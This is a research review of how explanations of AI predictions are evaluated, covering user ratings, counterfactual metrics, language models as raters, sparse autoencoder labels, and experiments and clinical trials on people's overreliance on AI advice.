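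All three groups then took a test without explanations. People who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. People who had seen useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses than those who had seen none, although the two groups' average errors did not differ significantly.

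People were equally satisfied with the AI after either kind of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Those who had seen useful explanations did not rate them as significantly more helpful either. Helpfulness ratings depended more on how well people had done, and those with smaller average errors tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of -0.32 between rating and error). Participants saw their test results before they answered the questionnaire, so some may have credited the explanations for a good result or blamed them for a bad one. Shymanski and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ratings do not predict how well people and AI perform together.

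### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, they rated their own understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

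Explanations of AI models can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. The participants, who had no technical background, tried to work out how a model behaved in general from explanations of individual cases. After the researchers examined their understanding, they felt they understood the model less well. A physician could likewise rate a few clear heatmaps highly just after reading them, then find that she cannot say what the network would do with the next radiograph.

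*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to AI may worsen the illusion of understanding. People may feel they already know whatever they could quickly look up. They may also assume that a shallow explanation from an authoritative source is deep.

Explanations can also improve people's understanding of an AI system while lowering their own ratings of that understanding, as happened in *Better Together?* (2024). Participants first rated their understanding after a short introduction. From the explanations, they then learned how much they had missed and realised they could not look at everything. If researchers compared explanations only by these ratings, an explanation that hid the system's complications might score highest.

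### Calculated measures and ratings of counterfactual explanations

Researchers often judge counterfactual explanations only by calculated measures, which, unlike ratings, don't record what people think. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether seven common measures match people's ratings.

Two of the measures describe how much the explanation changes the original case. Sparsity is the number of features it changes. Proximity is the total size of the changes:

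Proximity = |change in feature 1| + |change in feature 2| + … + |change in the last feature|

Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient, and the counterfactual explanation lowers his cholesterol from 260 to 220 and his blood pressure from 150 to 130. Two features change, so sparsity is 2. To add the changes, the researcher rescales each feature so that its values in the data run from -1 to 1. If cholesterol ranges from 100 to 500 and blood pressure from 100 to 200, the rescaled changes are 0.2 and 0.4, and proximity is their sum, 0.6. Lower values mean fewer or smaller changes, which researchers usually consider better.

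| Other measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to the five most similar training cases |
| Diversity | How statistically independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | Probability the model gives the new class, times the probability a second model gives it |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest training cases of any other class, divided by distance to the nearest ones of the predicted class |
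| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features, by SHAP, belongs to features that changed |

Liedeker and colleagues trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They used one technique to generate counterfactual explanations and picked 85 that covered a range of values on the seven measures. They recruited 167 people online. Each person rated 12 explanations, answering five questions on whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into a single quality score.

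Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with rated quality. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The correlations for the other six measures were between -0.1 and 0.1.

Some of these near-zero results hide opposite patterns in different datasets. In the mushroom dataset, ratings correlated negatively with sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity (between -0.38 and -0.64). In the weight category dataset, ratings correlated positively with diversity, the trust score and completeness (between 0.37 and 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for weight.

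That reading depends on how Liedeker and colleagues coded the answers. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, a negative correlation would mean that people liked explanations with more changes, and the trust score would be higher for explanations people liked less. Either way, the correlations would change sign between datasets, so no measure could serve as a general substitute for ratings.

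Combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of prediction model and tested each on explanations that were not used to train it. On average, guessing the mean rating every time was more accurate than using any kind of model that ran reliably. In one of the better cases, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. Much of that may be due to luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

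With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, these models would perform poorly even if the measures contained useful information. The sample was large enough to detect correlations of 0.5 or more within a dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that correlations below 0.3 would have little practical value, but the study could easily have missed correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation.

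The raters were mostly laypeople, and doctors might have judged the heart disease explanations differently. The study also used perceived quality as the standard for judging measures, but a measure can be useful without matching it. Completeness depends on which features the model relies on, which the raters couldn't see. One of the five questions was also about the model's prediction, so an explanation could lose points because a rater disagreed with the prediction.

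People's ratings correlate much more strongly with one another than with the calculated measures. Liedeker and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers to their five questions. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), satisfaction with 30 counterfactual explanations rose with ratings of their feasibility, consistency, completeness and trustworthiness. People may be answering every question from one overall impression, in which case a longer questionnaire would add little.

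### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of explanations for less than a small study with people would cost. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five techniques, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. The explanations covered four types of model, with artificial data and real data such as measurements of breast tumours. GPT-5.4 gave each explanation eight scores from 1 to 7 for qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step). It did so in four roles: a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user without technical knowledge. The main analysis used 9,988 sets of ratings of explanations in text form.

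Clarity received the highest average, 5.70, and actionability the lowest, 2.89. No technique came first on everything. SHAP led on faithfulness, counterfactual explanations on actionability, and a technique that measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled led on simplicity. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in each rating came from each part of the set-up:

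| What varied | Rating it affected most | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation technique | Faithfulness | 87% |
| Role given to GPT-5.4 | Simplicity | 71% |
| Type of model explained | Transparency | 28% |

Differences between artificial and real data were small.

GPT-5.4 had no good way to judge faithfulness, because it was given the explanation and a description of the case but could not run the model. The instructions did name the technique and the type of model, and GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, perhaps partly because of what it had learned about the two techniques in training. Its faithfulness ratings had almost no relationship with a deletion test (a correlation of -0.13). They did correlate with measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect SHAP scoring higher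 than LIME on both. GPT-5.4 also gave higher ratings for every quality when a chart accompanied the text. That included faithfulness, although a chart that makes an explanation clearer does not make it describe the model more accurately.

Other language models often disagreed with GPT-5.4 when rating the same explanations. The correlation between Claude Opus 4.7's ratings and GPT-5.4's ranged from 0.39 for whether an explanation gave enough information to 0.80 for simplicity. For Mistral Small 4, a smaller model, the correlation on simplicity was only 0.09.

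Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings with people's, but on few explanations. They recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one customer would leave a phone company. They then compared people's average ratings of four text explanations on eight qualities with GPT-5.4's. The correlation across the 32 pairs of ratings was 0.69.

This figure is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.4 can pick the explanation people would prefer. If people and GPT-5.4 both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even when the two disagree about which explanation is best. For individual qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to -0.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations. The comparison also averaged over the four roles, so it did not test whether GPT-5.4 playing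 a manager rates explanations as real managers would. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using language models to screen explanations before testing them on people.

### Labels for features inside a network

Language models also rate the features that sparse autoencoders find inside neural networks. There can be thousands of these features, and a person can only guess what each represents from the texts that activate it. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Bills and colleagues first automated this work for single neurons, and their approach has become standard for sparse autoencoders too.

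One language model writes a label for the feature, and a second uses the label to predict when the feature is active. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the first model read 40 short passages that activated the feature to different degrees, with the active words highlighted. To test the label, researchers can have the second model predict whether a new passage activates the feature, whether highlighted words are the active ones, or how strongly each word activates the feature.

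*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for a common version:

Automated interpretability score = number of correct predictions ÷ number of passages

Suppose a feature has the label "insurance claims" and is active in 5 of 20 new passages. If the second model predicts 18 of the 20 correctly, the score is 0.90. But a model that ignored the label and always answered "inactive" would score 0.75, so the score means little unless readers know how many passages activated the feature.

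Several recent studies have checked automated scores against people:

| Study | People | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) | Number not given | 100 | Most ratings within 2 points of GPT-4o's |
| *C²R* (2026) | 3 | 30 | 97.3% of predictions matched GPT-5-mini's; scores correlated at 0.74 |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 2 | 40 | Agreed with the automated pass or fail on 38 and 37 features |

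The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The average ratings that *Route Sparse Autoencoder* uses to compare settings differ by only about 0.3, so a gap of 2 points is large. In *C²R*, people and GPT-5-mini could have agreed on most predictions because most passages did not activate the feature. The correlation of 0.74 is more informative because it measures how consistently the features that scored well with people also scored well with GPT-5-mini. The two raters in *From Input to Output* judged whether an interpretation was plausible, which does not establish that it was correct.

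A stricter check requires features whose meaning researchers can establish independently. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features in image networks to concepts that people had already marked in the images. They made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and measured whether the matching feature responded to the change. Sparse autoencoders with a very large number of features sometimes did worse on this test, and those of moderate size did best. The method needs no new ratings from people, but it can assess only features that match a concept someone has already marked.

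Even an informative label may do little for its reader, as the simulated auditor's small gains in Guo and colleagues' toxic-data audit suggest.

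## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

Suppose a physician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the help of an AI that gives the right advice on 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With explanations, these rates rise to 95% and 80%. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, she gets the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice.

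| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Her accuracy rises by four points, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But she now repeats 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 12, so her overreliance rises from 60% to 80%. She also gets no more decisions right than the AI would have alone.

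The gain depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right about only 60 of the 100 decisions and she accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice, she would get 67 right without explanations and 65 with them. In this example, explanations raise her accuracy only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

Experimenters need to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly concludes that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also check that they leave correct output alone.

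### Judging the fat in a meal

People can ignore an AI's explanation when making their own decisions, but they have to study it if their task is to predict the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this difference matters. They used the same 24 photographs of meals in a proxy task, where participants predicted the AI's output, and in a real decision task.

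In the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge it as above a certain percentage. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. The AI was right 75% of the time.

Participants who saw explanations were given a different kind in each half of the session. One kind showed four meals that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized.

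| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy on the proxy task did not predict that showing similar meals would help people catch more of the AI's errors than listing ingredients would. People preferred the similar meals on the proxy task, but those making real decisions preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more, even though the lists left them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. People could notice that mistake when they saw four pictures of fries beside the photograph of the churros.

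In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more and found it more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations. They were also more accurate (74% against 68%), so the ratings were informative for this comparison. However, the ratings did not work for the harder task of choosing between two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they tested only one subject area and two kinds of explanation, so their results show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead but not that they usually do.

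Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made these participants think about them more carefully than people do when making ordinary decisions.

### Interfaces that make people think

One account of overreliance is that people rarely examine each explanation. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of explanations improves that impression. Cognitive forcing, a remedy for hasty judgement used in medicine, interrupts quick thinking at the moment of decision with a step such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried cognitive forcing with AI advice.

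In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

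| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter. Even so, people who had never seen the AI did far better on the questions it got wrong.

Overall accuracy barely changed. People's accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but the published averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% on the rest. This trade-off would still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

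Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is mixed. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could have been due to chance. A clearer reason for caution about ratings is that people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

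The researchers also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people made both choices correctly 2% of the time with the simple designs and 11% with the forcing designs. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. However, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, in choosing which ingredient to remove.

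### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain from being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. On this account, people should rely less on wrong advice when an explanation makes a hard task much easier to check, or when a correct answer earns them more.

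Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually about 80%. Some groups also saw the AI's path, which crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The experiments involved 731 people, and some of the comparisons below share participants.

| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
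| Form of the explanation | 340 | In medium and large mazes, written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a drawn path |
| Visibility of the error | 286 | Nobody followed wrong advice when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus for each correct maze | 114 | People overrelied less for 50 cents than for 1 cent |

Written directions worked no better than the suggestion alone, although they described the same path as the drawing. People had to trace them through the maze word by word, so the directions saved little effort. In a fifth experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

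The blue path result calls for caution, because only 15 people saw that path and a real AI that could tell its path crossed a wall would not have suggested that exit. The result shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but it is little evidence of how they respond to explanations that leave them to find the error themselves. The ordinary drawn path was also unusually helpful, because it contained a visible flaw every time the AI was wrong.

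This account is compatible with the idea that people skim explanations unless something makes them think. A 30-second wait removes much of the time a person would save by accepting the advice immediately, and a drawn path makes the advice easier to check. But because this account emphasises the effort and benefits of checking, it also predicts that people will overrely less when more depends on the decision.

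### Higher stakes

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. Fifty-two people looked at "X-rays" of computer-generated creatures and decided which had an imaginary bone disease. They diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with an AI that was right about 28 of them. The disease was mild and the bonus £1.50 for one group, while for the other the disease was life-threatening and the bonus £4.50, but people had to be more accurate to earn all of it.

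The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions with the AI but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. In the published estimates, the effect of high stakes almost exactly cancels this benefit, leaving no relationship between time and keeping a correct diagnosis. The estimates therefore don't support Johnson's stronger claim that, under high stakes, longer deliberation went with more deference to wrong advice.

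A larger reward may have helped in the mazes and not here because people could check their answers in the mazes. With enough patience, anyone can trace a path and know whether it reaches the exit. The creatures were ambiguous, and Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, extra effort reduces overreliance only when it lets people determine the right answer.

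The evidence is too weak to establish this. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the story about a deadly disease may not have made the task feel more important. The AI also gave no explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether higher stakes would make people read explanations more carefully.

### Changing one's mind

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people may pay little attention to explanations (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*). Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and chose again. Three groups also saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

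Spillner and colleagues checked whether participants were paying attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told them to choose the wrong answer. Although all participants had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. It also appeared on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

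When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, close to the AI's accuracy.

The format of the explanation affected how often people switched, even though all three formats conveyed the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, while highlights had no clear effect. The estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22.

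More switching did not always mean better judgement. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of small groups, but they fit the pattern in the opening example, where explanations make both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive.

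Longer explanations may persuade people more in other tasks too. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), the odds that people classifying news articles changed their decision were about three times as high after a detailed explanation from a GPT model as after a brief one. But only 51 decisions changed in the whole experiment.

Spillner and colleagues also found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. This raises a doubt about one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, which made people decide before they saw the AI's advice. The design may protect people from bad advice partly by attaching them to their own answers, in which case it would also make them reject good advice.

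### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn any prediction into fluent prose and adjust how persuasive it is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

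The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive version did not increase this further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate.

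In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The researchers then compared written explanations with the bare probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. They tested 100 students on visual puzzles and 80 on logic questions from a law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered ten questions and earned money for each correct answer. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. To catch an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one.

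| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Errors caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
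| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The paper has two versions with different conclusions from the puzzles. The first, from April 2026, states that written explanations made students substantially less able to recover from the AI's errors, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and more errors caught. The revision of August 2026, renamed *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports that the groups did not differ significantly in the errors they caught (p = .055), and that nothing added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy.

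The statistics in the first version could not have supported its claim. Its main test compared six sets of results at once. In one, students worked without the AI and got only 24.6% right. In another, an automatic policy used the AI's answer when the model was confident and a student's answer otherwise, and got 69.5% right. A gap that large could make the test significant even if explanations and probabilities worked equally well.

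The revised conclusion is safer, but it does not show that explanations and probabilities are equally good. Each student saw four wrong answers, so each group of 20 had 80 chances to catch an error. Students with explanations caught 13, while students with probabilities caught 30. The gap is large, but the experiment was too small to establish whether it would recur.

Both versions of the paper report that explanations helped students follow right answers and catch wrong ones on the logic questions. In contrast, Bansal and colleagues used questions from the same test and found that explanations added no significant benefit to showing the AI's recommendation and confidence. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument, whereas readers have to translate it back into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. The probabilities were also less useful for logic, because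 the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities.

Three problems are reasons to wait for a replication. The published test statistic for errors caught on the logic questions is identical to the one for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. All the students saw the same four wrong answers, so one or two plainly weak explanations could account for much of the benefit. No group answered the logic questions without the AI, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether 72.5% was better than the students would have done alone.

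### Finding errors in a model's reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out the reasoning in GPT-5's answers to questions on arithmetic, facts and logic. They inserted one error into some of the answers and asked 50 people to find the step that contained it. Reporting an error in an answer that had none counted as a false alarm.

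| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then steps | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy, while the most popular format, a plan followed by steps, was among the worst. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match what helps them check an answer.

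The difference in preference is only two people, 13 of 50 (26%) against 11 (22%). The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 people out of 26. The gap in locating errors is much larger and harder to dismiss. Comparisons with the last two formats in the table are less fair, because only those formats had errors inserted into the factual questions.

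Participants also knew they were looking for errors. The experiments with meals and mazes suggest that people making a decision often do not look for them. Someone with no reason to search may miss an error even when plain steps make it easy to find.

### When explanations helped

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from the large mazes. They were hard to solve alone, and the explanation was easy to check and exposed the AI's mistake. The experiment with bonuses reproduced the benefit of the drawn path. Cohen and colleagues' logic questions may be similar, since a reader can follow an argument and notice a bad step more easily than construct the argument herself.

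Another possibility is to let people compare an explanation with the evidence behind it. Some participants in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said they found the AI's errors this way. Their comments suggest how an explanation might help, but not how often it did.

A heatmap on a radiograph may save a physician little effort, because checking it takes the same expertise as making the diagnosis. Similar past cases with known diagnoses could be easier to use, as the similar meals were, but experiments with photographs of food cannot establish that they are.

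### What lay participants can show

Lay participants are well suited to testing causes. Researchers can randomly assign hundreds of them to different interfaces, make the task harder, and plant errors in known places, which they could not do with patients. Vasconcelos and colleagues could isolate the effort of checking in their maze experiments because they controlled the size of the maze and the form of the explanation, and kept the AI's accuracy the same.

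The rates of overreliance in these experiments are a poor guide to what physicians would do. Online participants often earn most by finishing quickly. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for choosing, on most questions, to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. A physician is accountable for her decisions and may catch errors that a layperson would miss. But she may also be tired, short of time and used to a system that is nearly always right.

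The experiments do not reproduce conditions in which errors are rare. Researchers need errors to study, so they commonly make the AI wrong in 20% to 40% of cases, and Cohen and colleagues chose difficult questions. Participants therefore see several errors within minutes. A physician whose system errs once in 50 patients may go days without seeing a mistake, and a 20-minute session cannot show whether she would still be checking its output when an error appeared.

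## Professionals using explanations at work

Professionals may use explanations better than online participants because they know the signs of a brain bleed, a stolen card or a faulty circuit board. Most trials with professionals use archived or invented cases, so they test expertise on decisions that have no real consequences. Researchers who study people at work can observe decisions that affect real cases, but they can rarely compare the same decisions with and without an explanation.

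### Heatmaps and biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians cope with a biased model. In the study, 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

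Clinicians judged some cases without AI. For others, they saw predictions from a standard model or from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to spot the fault.

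Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and heatmaps did not reliably reduce the harm. Clinicians who saw heatmaps lost 2.3 points less, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A gain of 7.2 points would undo nearly two thirds of the harm, so the trial does not rule out a useful partial benefit.

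To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong area and then conclude that they should rely less on the prediction. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, which may have made it harder to draw that conclusion.

### Bleeds, circuit boards and lung lesions

Annotations did better in a trial on brain bleeds, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues gave an earlier account in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024). In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians, including trainees, each read 50 head scans three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict on whether there was a bleed, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right about 80% of the cases.

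Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. According to Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who would get a scan right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis to about 88%.

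That figure overstates what the annotations contributed. It comes from comparing correct annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's verdict and leaves out the scans the AI got wrong. The annotations' value for decision-making would be the difference between the results with annotated advice and with plain advice across all the scans.

Gaube and colleagues also found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. This may be partly because an AI that is usually right gives people more right advice to reject than wrong advice to follow. If an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a clinician who rejects 15% of the right advice makes six errors, while one who follows half of the wrong advice makes five. Underreliance can therefore cause more errors even among people who are much worse at spotting wrong advice than at accepting right advice.

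The clearest benefit comes from factory inspection. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at an electronics factory check product images for defects, making 9,600 assessments in total. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw a heatmap. The heatmap raised performance by 7.7 percentage points (3.3 to 12.0). In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays, and heatmaps raised performance by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

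These gains were measured by comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones, unlike the figure from the brain scans. Senoner and colleagues had also registered both experiments in advance, so they could not choose their main measure after seeing the results.

In these tasks, a heatmap shows people where to look, and what they see there is mostly enough to decide. A worker can check the highlighted solder joint for a crack. But someone deciding between pneumonia and heart failure can't rely on any one spot on the X-ray, and also has to weigh the patient's history and blood tests. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help most when they let people check the advice.

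The trials may also disagree less than they seem to. Senoner and colleagues tested models that made ordinary errors, whereas the failure in Jabbour and colleagues' trial occurred with models built to mislead. With the standard model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heatmaps were associated with a slightly larger gain, which is in the same direction as the factory result.

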